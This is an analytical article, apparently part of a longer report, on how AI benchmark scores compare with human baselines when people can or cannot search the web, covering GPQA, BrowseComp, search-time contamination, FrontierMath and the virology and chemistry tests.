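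Among students the pattern may be the reverse, judging by the title of Spitzer, Langsdorf and colleagues (2025), *Low-performing students benefit mostly from Open-Book Examinations*. This may be because weaker students need to look up more facts on a course exam, whereas people who already know what to look for have an advantage on a complicated clinical question.

An older study, *The Effect of Open- vs. Closed-Book Testing on Performance*, tested medical students and practising paediatricians on a paediatrics exam with and without books. Books significantly raised the students' average score but made no significant difference to that of the paediatricians, who outscored the students in both conditions. The paediatricians' closed-book and open-book scores correlated strongly, while the students' correlated only weakly. An unaided score may therefore be a reasonable substitute for a search-aided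 one among specialists in their own field, but not among beginners.

Effort affects these results as well. The internists' trial exam didn't count towards certification, so they had less reason to search hard. In a 2023 comparison that Almanac summarised, family doctors were more often right on a higher-stakes assessment than on a lower-stakes one of similar difficulty, though they also used time and references differently.

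### When searching makes people less accurate

Exams mostly cover subjects on which reliable pages are plentiful. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments on recent news, for which reliable pages are scarcer. In the first, 3,006 Americans judged articles within 48 hours of publication. The researchers encouraged a random group of them to search for more information first. Six professional fact-checkers judged the same articles. Participants encouraged to search were 19% (5.7 percentage points) more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true.

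In the second experiment, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. Of those who had correctly called a false article false, 17.6% changed their answer to true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true corrected themselves. The effect was about as large for articles three to six months old and for articles about COVID-19.

In the last experiment, a browser extension recorded the Google results people saw, and the harm was concentrated among those who saw lower-quality ones. Aslett and colleagues explain this with *data voids*, topics on which a search returns little except unreliable pages. False stories often use distinctive phrases, and anyone who searches for one is likely to find other sites repeating the story.

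Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles from low-quality sources. So part of the effect may be a general increase in belief, which lowers scores on false articles and raises them on true ones. A test that mixed true and false articles could show a smaller drop in scores, or none.

*COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* found that searching helped. Its 104 participants rated misleading videos before and after an internet search, and their average credibility rating fell from 2.2 to 1.9. They found the videos rather unconvincing even before searching, and the before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of searching from that of thinking again. This is weaker evidence than Aslett and colleagues' randomised experiments, but it is a reason not to assume that searching always increases belief in false claims.

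Search can also mislead people about their own knowledge. Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) found that searching raised people's ratings of what they knew about unrelated topics. According to PsyPost's *Searching the internet inflates estimates of internal knowledge*, participants either looked up the answers to everyday questions, such as how zips work, or were told not to. They then rated how well they could explain the answers, before rating their knowledge of the unrelated topics.

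In *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, Eliseev and Marsh (2023) replicated the inflated confidence in four experiments. People who had searched for explanations rated their own ability higher than people who had read the same explanations without searching, so reading alone doesn't account for the effect. In *Information without knowledge*, Fisher, Smiley and Grillo had people study for a quiz by searching for information or by receiving the same information directly. The searchers did worse on the quiz but were at least as confident of having mastered the material.

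A related 2011 study in *Science* reported that difficult trivia questions made people slower to respond to internet-related words in a version of the Stroop task, as if not knowing an answer made them think of the internet. Two later attempts failed to reproduce this, and Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, found no conclusive support for it either. These failures don't count against Fisher, Goddu and Keil's result, which concerns how people rate their knowledge rather than what comes to mind when they lack an answer.

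On a test that allows blanks, a searcher who overrates what she has learned may answer when she should abstain, which lowers her precision. Overconfidence doesn't change accuracy when everyone must answer every question. Testers who want scores with and without search from the same people should run the unaided part first, as Al-Sharbatti and colleagues did, so that searching can't affect how people answer from memory.

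### Where the gap is large and where it is small

Search changes a score by correcting some wrong answers and spoiling some right ones. Suppose a share *u* of people answer a question correctly unaided. If search corrects a share *f* of the wrong answers and spoils a share *m* of the right ones, then

gain from search = *f*(1 − *u*) − *mu*

In Aslett and colleagues' second experiment, searching corrected 5.8% of wrong answers (*f*) and spoiled 17.6% of right ones (*m*), leaving aside people who were undecided. At those rates, searching improves accuracy only if fewer than about a quarter of people start with the right answer. On the Gulf respiratory exam, if sources spoiled no right answers, they corrected 37% of wrong answers on recall questions but only 3% on higher-order questions. Unaided scores on the two types were almost identical, so the difference can't be due to recall questions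 having more room for improvement.

One experiment shows that the benefit of searching depends on how familiar the topic is. Siebenhaar and Alpers (2026), in *Consulting Dr. Google*, gave 243 people without training in psychology or medicine a description of a friend with depression, social phobia or grief. A random half searched the internet before answering seven questions on diagnosis and treatment, and the others relied on memory. On social phobia, searching raised the average score from 58% to 76%. On depression, which people recognise more easily, the two groups' scores were nearly equal, at 81% and 82%. On grief, the searchers scored slightly lower, but the difference was not significant.

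The gain was largest on the least familiar facts. From memory, 9% of people could name social phobia, compared with 59% of those who searched. But people don't always gain much from searching for facts they don't know. In a second experiment, when people were asked which medication was appropriate for anorexia, 11% answered correctly from memory and 14% with search.

Search access raises human scores most when few people remember the answer, the question supplies good search terms, and a reliable page states the answer plainly. It helps little when most people already know the answer, or when they must diagnose a patient before they know what to search for. A short time limit reduces the gain further, and unreliable pages can make people score lower with search than without it.

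Labeling a question "recall" or "application" only roughly predicts how much search access will raise scores. Imperial's students gained 14 points on understanding and application questions. Davies and colleagues suggest that some of those answers were available online, and that some students may have been capable of the reasoning but lacked a fact it required. A tester can estimate the gap better by searching for the answers before recruiting anyone. If they turn up within a couple of minutes, a model's lead over people working from memory is weak evidence of how it would compare with the same people using search.

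## How questions are made resistant to search, and how they lose that resistance

If a searcher can find most of a test's answers within a couple of minutes, people with search and strong models will both score near the top, and their scores won't distinguish them. Test writers have therefore tried to write *search-resistant questions*, which a capable person outside the field usually cannot answer even with time and unrestricted web access. A question can lose this resistance as the content of the web changes.

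### Trying questions on people from other fields

The most direct way to check that a question resists search is to let people search for the answer and see whether they fail. GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"), a science test that David Rein and colleagues released in 2023, uses this method. An expert in biology, physics or chemistry writes a question with four options. Two other experts in the field answer it, and so do three *non-expert validators*, who are skilled in another field and have web access.

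*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses GPQA to study models' reasoning, summarises the results. The validators spent more than 30 minutes per question on average, with unrestricted web access, and got 34% right. Experts got 65% right, and blind guessing would get 25%. On a scale where guessing scores 0% and a perfect score is 100%, the validators scored about 12% and the experts about 53%.

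Experts are included because outsiders can't tell whether a question they got wrong is difficult, ambiguous or marked with the wrong answer. The experts' accuracy rises to 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised in retrospect, so some of their errors came from the difficulty of the questions rather than faulty answer keys.

With three validators each spending half an hour per question, this method takes about 670 hours of searching for GPQA's 448 questions, whereas trying one question on a model takes minutes.

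### Discarding questions that models can answer

For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested each submitted question on several leading models before people reviewed it. They kept a short-answer question only if the models failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if the models did worse on average than random guessing. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and people with graduate degrees, wrote the questions for a share of $500,000 in prizes. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then refined and selected questions in two rounds, and 2,500 became the public test.

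The rules also required questions to be "non-searchable". But the review process didn't include having an outsider look for the answers online, so contributors and reviewers had to judge whether a question met this requirement. One sample question is about how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. A patient searcher might well answer it by finding the right anatomical paper.

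GPT-4o initially scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. Phan and colleagues say these low scores are partly by design, but also present them as evidence of a large gap between models and human experts. The scores are poor evidence of such a gap, because a test made up of questions that a student had already got wrong would give her a low mark however much she knew.

### Working backwards from the answer

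BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. *LakeQA* (2026) describes how each writer started with a fact that would be the answer and added conditions until no other answer met them. The writer then checked that up to five simple searches didn't reveal the answer, and that the models of the time, including OpenAI's research agent, failed to find it. If another person could find it within ten minutes, the writer added more conditions.

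For example, suppose the answer is one of 8,000 lighthouses, and the question gives four facts about it, such as the hobby of its last keeper. Checking a suggested lighthouse takes four lookups, but finding the right one without a lead could take thousands, because no search engine lists lighthouses by their keepers' hobbies.

The writer knows that the intended lighthouse fits the clues, but not whether any of the other 7,999 also do. If each clue is true of one lighthouse in twenty, and the clues are independent, then on average about one other lighthouse will fit three clues by chance. A fourth clue reduces that average to 0.05. Later tests in this style include a direct search for other correct answers. For *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), several language models suggested alternative answers, and people checked whether any of these answers met every condition.

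*LiveBrowseComp* also reports a trial in which people using only web search solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried, although they had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. On *HyperBrowseComp* (2026), a multilingual test in the same style, 244 of 423 questions received no correct answer in five runs by search-equipped models.

People with search access tend to fail GPQA and BrowseComp questions for different reasons. A GPQA validator may have the right page open and not understand it, while a BrowseComp searcher would recognise the answer on sight but has no direct way to find it. A low search-aided baseline therefore mostly reflects the searchers' expertise on tests like GPQA, and their persistence and luck on tests like BrowseComp.

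### Using problems with no published answer

Another way to defeat search is to ask something whose answer isn't online. *Humanity's Last Exam* accepts questions based on unpublished research, FrontierMath consists of unpublished mathematics problems, and the Virology Capabilities Test draws on laboratory know-how that people seldom write down.

Epoch AI has gone further by collecting open problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. Search can't retrieve an answer that nobody has found, but a computer can check a proposed solution. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) recommends this approach for models that have caught up with experts. However, the human score starts at zero, so the test can't show how a model compares with a person who has search.

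### How filtering lowers the score

Choosing questions that people got wrong lowers those people's measured score even if the chosen questions are no harder than the rest. Suppose three validators try 1,000 questions, and each has an independent 34% chance of getting each question right. The tester keeps only the questions that at most one validator got right.

| Validators who were right | Questions out of 1,000 | Kept? |
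|---|---|---|
| None | 287 | Yes |
| One | 444 | Yes |
| Two | 229 | No |
| Three | 39 | No |

The tester keeps about 732 questions. The validators made 2,196 attempts at them and were right 444 times, so their measured accuracy is 20%. Yet all the questions are alike, and a new validator would still get 34% of the kept ones right. In general, if each validator is right with probability *p*, this rule gives

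measured accuracy = *p* / (1 + 2*p*)

For people who guess blindly among four options, *p* is 25% and the measured accuracy is about 17%. The usual correction for guessing therefore gives wrong results on a filtered set. It would turn the validators' 20%, achieved after half an hour of searching, into −6%, wrongly implying that they did worse than guessers.

Real questions differ in difficulty, so a filter also selects harder ones. Suppose validators have an 18% chance of answering correctly on half the questions and a 50% chance on the other half, which again averages 34%. After the same filter, their measured accuracy on the kept questions is 17%, while new validators would get 29%. Of the 17-point drop, 5 points come from the kept questions being harder. The other 12 come from using the same failures both to choose the questions and to score the validators.

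GPQA Diamond is a subset of 198 GPQA questions that most AI companies report scores on. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), it consists of questions that the expert validators answered correctly and that no more than one of three non-experts did. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* says that most non-experts answered incorrectly, which is equivalent when there are three non-experts.

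Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives scores of 34% for non-experts and 65% for experts on these 198 questions, but the selection rule makes both scores impossible. If at most one of three non-expert validators was right on each question, their accuracy on the subset can't exceed 33.3%, and the first example suggests that it should be nearer 20%. The experts would have scored 100%, because a question qualified only if they answered it correctly. Both figures belong to the wider set, so comparing them with a model's Diamond score means comparing results on different questions.

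The validators' own score on GPQA Diamond would be no better as a baseline, because its questions were selected partly because the validators got them wrong. A proper search-aided baseline needs people who had no part in the selection.

Filtering against models has the opposite effect. *K-BrowseComp*, the Korean browsing test, has a verified set and a synthetic set, and its makers optimised the synthetic set to make models fail. Four native speakers solved 1 of 30 verified questions and 8 of 30 synthetic ones. GPT-5.5 solved 15 and 11 respectively, so it led them by 14 questions on the verified set and 3 on the synthetic set. The samples are small, but a tester could report either lead as the gap between people and models.

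### Rare knowledge or reasoning

Companies often present GPQA as a test of reasoning. The newsletter From the New World objects that a question written so that clever generalists fail must test very specific expertise. On this view, a high score shows that a model can retrieve facts that people can't find with a search engine, but is weak evidence of how well it reasons.

Vals AI describes the questions in nearly the opposite way, as requiring deep understanding and reasoning rather than recall or search. A sample question on its page suggests that both descriptions are partly right. The task is to choose which of four energy differences would let someone tell apart two quantum states with lifetimes of one and ten nanoseconds. The energy of a short-lived state is uncertain by roughly the reduced Planck constant divided by the state's lifetime. For the shorter lifetime this is about 7 × 10⁻⁷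 electronvolts, and only one of the four options is larger.

The calculation takes one line. The hard part for an outsider is realising that the uncertainty principle applies, because the question doesn't name it. The outsider who searched for why a steel bolt snapped had the same problem. The expert's advantage is therefore knowledge of which idea to apply, which many people would count as part of reasoning.

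Some models have a thinking mode, in which they work on a problem at length before they begin their answer. In Vals AI's GPQA results, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 79.5% with this mode off and 85.9% with it on, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 67.4% to 75.3%. These gains could come from better recall as well as more reasoning, since Calderon and colleagues found that writing out intermediate steps also helps models recall facts they have encoded. The scores with thinking off don't show what the models can do without reasoning, because Vals AI's prompts ask for step-by-step reasoning in both modes.

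Giving non-experts the missing term and letting them search again, as suggested for the bolt, would test the objection more directly.

The dispute matters less when comparing models with people who search. A person who needs an answer to a chemistry question benefits from a model that supplies the missing idea, whether that counts as retrieval or reasoning. The objection is much stronger against using a GPQA score to argue that a model reasons better than people in general.

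### Near the ceiling

GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond when the test came out. By September 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best result on Vals AI's list, at 95.5%. Artificial Analysis has since measured 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra, or about seven wrong answers out of 198.

Some of those may be faults in the test. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looked for questions on which the pattern of models' answers casts doubt on the official answer. It flagged 6 of the 165 GPQA Diamond questions it examined, or 3.6%. On these, weaker models answered almost at random, while stronger ones agreed on an option the answer key marks wrong. The key could be mistaken, or the stronger models could have chosen an option designed to mislead non-experts. Either way, a difference of a point or two between leading models no longer means much.

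Vals AI has archived the test and doesn't run it on new models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists both GPQA Diamond and the original version of *Humanity's Last Exam* as legacy tests. Its current index uses HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Epoch AI called GPQA "clearly saturated" in May 2026, but its *Included benchmarks* still lists GPQA Diamond among the 59 tests behind its capabilities index, where it can help place older and weaker models.

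Questions become easier to look up when their answers reach the web. Models' high scores don't have this effect, so a test that is too easy for models may still be hard for people with search.

### Finding the test online

Once a test is public, copies of it spread to data repositories, revision sites and forums. A search agent taking the test can then find the questions or answers online, which is called *search-time contamination*. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides it into three levels.

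| Level | What the agent finds | How the researchers detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata leakage | Search results that point to pages about the test, such as its dataset page | They match web addresses against a list of patterns |
| Question-context leakage | The question's wording, or the article behind it, without the answer | They measure the longest run of text that the page shares with the question |
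| Explicit answer leakage | The question together with its answer | A language model reads the page and looks for direct evidence of the answer |

Wang and colleagues mainly studied Tongyi Deep Research, a search agent whose queries and page visits are open to inspection, on six sets of medical questions. On MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent found about a quarter of the questions online together with their answers. The share was much lower on newer tests, at about 1% on MedXpertQA and 2% on a medical subset of *Humanity's Last Exam*.

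Once the agent found the answer, it usually answered correctly. On MedQA, a set of American licensing questions, its provisional answer was right in 8% of such cases on the turn when it found the answer, and in 90% one turn later. The 8% is artificially low because it counts turns without a provisional answer as wrong.

The paper estimates that scores were inflated by up to 4%. This figure comes from the subset of *Humanity's Last Exam* and matches the difference between the agent's overall score there (24.8%) and its score on questions for which its searches returned no pages about the test (20.8%). But the agent found an explicit answer for only 3 of the 149 questions, so copied answers can have added at most two percentage points.

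Comparing groups of questions this way also assumes that the groups are equally hard. An agent probably searches longer on a hard question, which gives it more chances to find a copy. On MedMCQA, where leaks were most common, the agent scored lower on questions for which its searches returned pages about the test (86%) than on the others (90%). Taken at face value, this would mean that contamination lowered its score.

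Another rough estimate for MedMCQA uses the questions whose answers the agent found. The agent got 95% of these right, compared with 72% on the whole test with search switched off. If these questions were of average difficulty, leaked answers explain about 5 of the 15 points that search added. Leaked answers could therefore inflate scores by more than 4 points on an old, widely copied test, and by less on a new one.

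A leak doesn't always affect the score much. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks added at most two percentage points.

People with search can find the same pages. Someone who pastes a sentence from a licensing question into a search engine may get a revision site with the answer marked. A tester who collects a search-aided baseline on a public test should therefore check participants' browsing histories for copies of the test, as Wang and colleagues checked the pages the agent visited.

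### Searching or remembering

A model can also answer a search question from memory, without finding anything. *LiveBrowseComp* reports three experiments on how often this happens on BrowseComp.

In the first, the researchers removed all tools, gave each model four attempts per question, and counted a success if any attempt was right. MiniMax M2.5 succeeded on 44.5% of BrowseComp questions from memory alone, and six models averaged 26.1%.

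In the second, they gave the models a fixed library of documents to search, after removing every document that supported the correct answer. Average success fell from 26.1% closed-book to 6.2%, and MiniMax M2.5's fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. Models that could have given the right answer from memory apparently dropped it when their searches didn't support it.

In the third, the researchers traced where the key information in each query first appeared. More than half of the queries came from the models' own ideas rather than from anything they had retrieved. When a search returned supporting evidence, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

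*LiveBrowseComp* concludes that agents often guess from memory and use the web for confirmation. The first experiment is good evidence that memory contributes a lot to BrowseComp scores. The other two experiments are weaker evidence. The doctored library still contained documents chosen to look relevant, and a careful person who searched it without success might also abandon a correct hunch. Searching from one's own ideas is not a fault either, and the materials engineer does it when she types "stress corrosion cracking", but the agents' low use of retrieved evidence is harder to excuse.

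The researchers then wrote 335 new questions, each of which depends on at least one fact published in the previous 90 days. They took these facts from databases of films, video games, sports results, earthquakes, software vulnerabilities and news, and left out widely reported events. Three people tried each question with web search, and the researchers discarded any question that at least one of them solved within 30 minutes. The final answer can still be old. One question starts from a software flaw disclosed in 2026 and leads to a related flaw, and the answer is the related flaw's year, 2020.

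Without tools, every model scored below 2% on these questions. With search, eleven models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. Individual models scored 14 to 36 points lower than they had on BrowseComp. People using web search solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of BrowseComp's. The best model's lead over people was 47 points on BrowseComp and 12 points on the new questions.

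That comparison depends on the new questions being equally hard to search for, and the equal human scores support this. However, models may have more trouble than people reaching very recent pages, for instance if their search tool covers those pages less well. That would lower the models' scores for reasons unrelated to memory.

Answering from memory is a shortcut in a test of searching, but it is evidence for the claim that models know more than people. MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5% from memory, while people who had at least two hours to search scored 30%. But the model had four attempts at each question, and the six-model average is below the human figure even with that advantage. BrowseComp's answers have also leaked into public data, so the models may have memorised some of them from the test itself.

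### Fresh questions, private questions and blocked sites

Fresh questions guard against both remembered and leaked answers, but only for a while. Last month's facts will appear in some later model's training text, and people will copy questions once they are published.

Writing replacement questions by hand is slow. *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automated the work with three language-model agents. The first searches the web for facts dating from 2026 and builds questions from them. The second rejects unreliable facts and older ones that are too well known. The third represents each question as a network of clues and looks for shortcuts to the answer.

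The result was 400 questions in English and 400 in Chinese. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 46.2% on the English set with web tools and 9.0% without them. Six people with a browser but no AI assistant solved 22% of the questions they tried within a two-hour limit. The quality of these questions is less certain than that of hand-written ones. When people checked a sample of 400 against the supporting evidence, 87.8% passed every check. The rest had some defect, so searchers may have given up on some questions that had no sound answer.

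*EvoBrowseComp* describes a plan to replace questions once a year, dropping any that most leading models can answer without tools. This keeps the test hard for models to answer from memory, but a human baseline from one year doesn't apply to the next year's questions, so testers need to recruit people again.

Keeping questions private slows their loss of resistance to search without having to replace them. Phan and colleagues keep some questions for *Humanity's Last Exam* private, so that a model that does much better on the public ones will attract suspicion. Five of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis' current index are private, though HLE-Diamond is not. But outsiders can't check the answer key of a private test. An audit like the one that flagged six GPQA questions requires access to the questions, and so does collecting a new human baseline.

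Blocking known sources of leaks during the test is easier, but a blocklist covers only the sites its author thought of, so it easily misses copies on forums and revision sites. Leakage also depends heavily on where the questions came from, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues' results for another agent, Valyu, show. Valyu seems to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, and it found no leaked answers for 100 MedQA questions. Its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles.

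They recommend a stricter version, in which every agent searches the same closed collection of documents and testers publish the full record of each agent's searches. People could search the same collection, which would also keep the test's answers away from both sides. But they would be searching a small, fixed library with an unfamiliar tool, so their score would be a less useful measure of how they do on the open web.

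## Specialists with web access against models without it

When the answer is on a web page, a person with a browser easily beats a model without one, as happened on SimpleQA. On questions that are hard to answer by searching, specialists with web access have often scored below models that had only stored knowledge and reasoning. This pairing favors people more than any other, so a clear win for the model is strong evidence of its ability if the people knew the field, had enough time and had a reason to try.

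### The FrontierMath competition

FrontierMath's unpublished problems range from upper-undergraduate level to ones that Fields Medalists find difficult. In 2025 Epoch AI, which runs the test, held a competition at MIT to see how people would do on it. About forty people took part, some undergraduates with strong competition records and others specialists who had or were pursuing graduate degrees. They formed eight teams of four or five and had 4.5 hours for 23 problems. They could search the internet and write code, but could not use generative AI or contact anyone outside their team.

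The human teams competed against OpenAI's o4-mini on its medium reasoning setting. On FrontierMath, models can run Python code but can't search the web. The model solved 22% of the problems and the average team solved 19%, with most teams between 13% and 26%. The eight teams together solved 35%, counting a problem as solved if any team solved it.

The model solved five problems, the average team solved between four and five, and the teams combined solved eight. Those eight included all five that the model solved. Epoch AI treats the model and the average team as roughly level.

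Pooling gives people eight attempts at each problem and the model only one, but the advantage was smaller than this suggests because the teams mostly solved the same problems. If each team had an independent 19% chance on every problem, at least one team would have solved 81% of them. The actual figure was 35%. Eight problems were solved, each by more than four teams on average, and no team solved the other fifteen.

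The organisers also chose problems that reduced the model's advantage in breadth. FrontierMath covers subjects from number theory to differential geometry, and nobody follows current research in all of them. Seven of the competition's problems were general ones that a strong undergraduate could attempt. The other sixteen came from four fields that participants knew: topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory.

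Epoch AI made this choice because it wanted to compare mathematical reasoning rather than knowledge. It thought models were very likely already ahead of people on the full benchmark. The competition is a reasonable test of how people and a model reason about familiar material, but a poor test of whether a model knows more than any person, because the organisers deliberately removed much of the difference in knowledge.

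### How 19% became 30–50%

Epoch AI proposes a human baseline of 30–50% for the full benchmark, well above the average team's score. It made two adjustments to reach this estimate.

Epoch first adjusted for missing expertise. No team had specialists in all four advanced fields, so the average score of 19% probably understates what a fully staffed team would achieve. The pooled score of 35% overstates it because pooling gives extra attempts. Epoch therefore estimated 20–30% for the competition problems.

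The second adjustment was for difficulty. FrontierMath sorts its problems into tiers, and research-level problems made up a much larger share of the competition than of the full benchmark. The organisers therefore calculated a score for each tier and weighted it by the tier's share of the full benchmark.

| Tier | Problems in the competition | Share of the competition | Share of the full benchmark | What one problem is worth after reweighting |
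|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (undergraduate) | 4 | 17% | 20% | 5 points |
| 2 (graduate) | 3 | 13% | 40% | 13.3 points |
| 3 (research) | 16 | 70% | 40% | 2.5 points |

Reweighting raised the average team's score from 19% to about 30% and the pooled teams' score from 35% to 52%, giving a range of about 30% to 52%.

The same method overestimates o4-mini's score on the full benchmark, predicting about 37% when the model scored 19%. o4-mini solved five problems in the competition, and its reweighted score can reach 37% only if two of them were from Tier 2, so those two problems account for 27 of the 37 points. The competition's easier problems may also have been easy for their tiers, as the organisers suspect. If reweighting inflated the human scores as much as the model's, the human range would be about 15–27%.

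People who reuse these figures can easily drop such qualifications. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, which places people and models on one scale of ability, lists the pooled 35% as the score of a "Committee of Domain Experts". But undergraduates made up about half of most teams, and the eight teams worked separately, whereas a committee of specialists could have divided up the problems and checked each other's work.

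### Errors in the problems, and scores since

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out in June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the final share of problems with fatal errors was 42% across all four tiers. Of the 300 problems in the first three tiers, which include all the competition problems, reviewers corrected 123 and removed 5.

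The competition used the uncorrected version. If its 23 problems had errors at the same rate, about ten were faulty, and a team that solved one of those correctly might have received no credit. If nobody got credit for any of the ten, the average team solved 34% of the 13 sound problems, the model 38% and the pooled teams 62%. All three scores rise, but their order stays the same because the teams and the model were graded against the same answer key. However, the model led the average team by less than one problem, so a single corrected answer could close the gap or widen it.

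The audit matters more when someone compares the old human range of 30–50% with a new model's score. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected Tiers 1–3, according to Epoch. Comparing that score with the human range is unfair to the people, who had to work with the faulty problems.

The same allowance for faults raises the reweighted human scores from 30% to about 52% for a single team, and from 52% to about 91% for eight teams together. A single team would still be far behind Claude Fable 5. Eight teams together might match it, but only if the reweighting is sound, the faults are equally common in every tier, and they all fall on problems that nobody solved. The check against o4-mini gives good reason to doubt the reweighting.

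OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 97.6% on Tier 4, a set of even harder problems. This corresponds to solving 40 of the 41 problems that remain private. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, but Claude Fable 5, from a rival company, also scores high on this tier, at 88%. The competition included no Tier 4 problems, so it provides no human score for comparison.

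### The Virology Capabilities Test

A test of practical virology produced a much larger gap between people and a model. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, describes the test in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. Sixty-eight virologists submitted more than 500 questions based on problems from their own work. Other experts reviewed and edited them, and the team discarded any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web. This left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image.

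To get a human baseline, SecureBio gave each virologist questions matched to the specialties they had named. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) adds that the virologists had not written or reviewed the questions they answered. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* and eWeek both report that the virologists had internet access.

The experts averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. These scores cover different questions, so it is better to compare o3 with each expert on that expert's own set, where o3 outscored 94% of the experts. Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median expert.

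The design avoids the selection effects that distort people's scores on GPQA Diamond and models' scores on *Humanity's Last Exam*. SecureBio's experts didn't help select the questions they answered, and the selection process SecureBio describes didn't involve models.

But discarding searchable questions also makes internet access less useful. The experts' 22.1% may be close to what they would have scored from memory, and testing them on comparable questions without the web would show how close. The result is therefore good evidence that o3 outperformed specialists on questions where searching rarely helps, but weak evidence about other questions a virologist might look up.

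A virologist with a difficult problem would also ask colleagues, but a search-aided baseline doesn't allow that. A virologist writing for SecureBio recalls showing results to several people who had each spent years on versions of the same technique. A group of specialists would be harder for a model to outperform than one specialist with a browser.

### Why the scores are so low

Experts got fewer than a quarter of the questions right in their own specialties, partly because the scoring is all-or-nothing. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes the rule for a revised version of the test. Each question has four to ten statements, and a test-taker gets credit only for selecting every correct statement and no incorrect one.

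If someone judges each statement correctly with probability *a*, and the errors are independent, the chance of getting a question with *n* statements right is

score = *aⁿ*

If errors on a question's five statements were independent, the experts' 22.1% would correspond to judging 74% of statements correctly, and o3's 43.8% to judging 85%. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, so these figures are rough, but they show how an 11-point difference in judging statements can double the score. The scoring rule applies to both the experts and o3 and doesn't change which scores higher, but it makes "twice as good as experts" a misleading summary.

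Strict scoring also makes lucky guesses rare. Someone guessing at random would get a four-statement question right about one time in sixteen, and a ten-statement question about one time in a thousand.

Images don't seem to explain the low human scores. Virologists look at images in their work, and models have tended to be weaker at visual reasoning than at text, so image questions should favor the virologists. On the 107 text-only questions in the revised version, experts scored 21.1%, almost the same as on the original test with images. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, ran 27 models on eight biology tests and found that o3 scored about twice as high as experts on the original text-only questions. Justen reports that the best models did this without any tools.

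The answer key is another possible cause. Each answer is one that a few virologists agreed on, so a virologist with an unusual but sound approach would lose marks. SecureBio concludes that individual experts were worse than expected at identifying their field's consensus, and suggests that models do well because their training text contains the views of many experts. SecureBio also noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the key, and some of the key's answers to those questions may be wrong.

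### Newer models on the same kind of test

The gap has grown since 2025. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% on the original virology test and beat every expert who had taken it. Gemini 3.1 Pro had already beaten them all too. In November, Reflection tested thirteen open models, whose weights anyone can download, without tools on the revised text-only questions. The best of them, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%.

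SecureBio has built three related tests, with expert scores of their own. Two use the same all-or-nothing format, and World-Class Biology requires written answers.

| Test | Expert score | Pre-release GPT-5.5 | Best of the 13 open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology, original version | 22.1% (average) | 52.0% | Not tested |
| Virology, revised, text only | 21.1% | Not tested | 56.4% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Median below 33% | 56.2% | 59.3% |
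| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Median below 31% | 64.7% | 61% |
| World-Class Biology | Average below 14% | 53.2% | 47.9% |

World-Class Biology has no answer options to recognise, and the models' lead on it is at least as large as on the other tests, so the format of the virology questions can't fully explain their lead. However, only the original virology baseline clearly comes from people with internet access, and the other experts may have worked unaided.

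Models haven't always outscored experts on biology tests. In 2025 AI Frontiers reported that o3 scored 78% on ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, where experts averaged 79%. On the harder BioLP-bench, o4-mini scored 34% and experts 38%. Both differences were small, and both models are now old.

### ChemBench

ChemBench partly compares specialists who have web access with models that don't, because the chemists could search on only some of the questions. It contains 2,788 questions, from textbook exercises to items built from chemical databases, and nineteen chemists worked on a subset of 236. *A Benchmark Resource for Chemistry-Focused LLM Evaluation*, a summary of the study, says that they could use web search and the drawing program ChemDraw on part of this subset, but not language models or help from other people. Körner confirms in *Artificial intelligence in modern chemistry*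 that the models worked without outside resources.

OpenAI's o1-preview scored almost twice as high as the best chemist. That chemist's overall score combines questions answered from memory with questions answered using tools, so it can't serve as a baseline for people working either with or without search. Separate scores for the two kinds of question would show how much of the model's lead remains when people can search.

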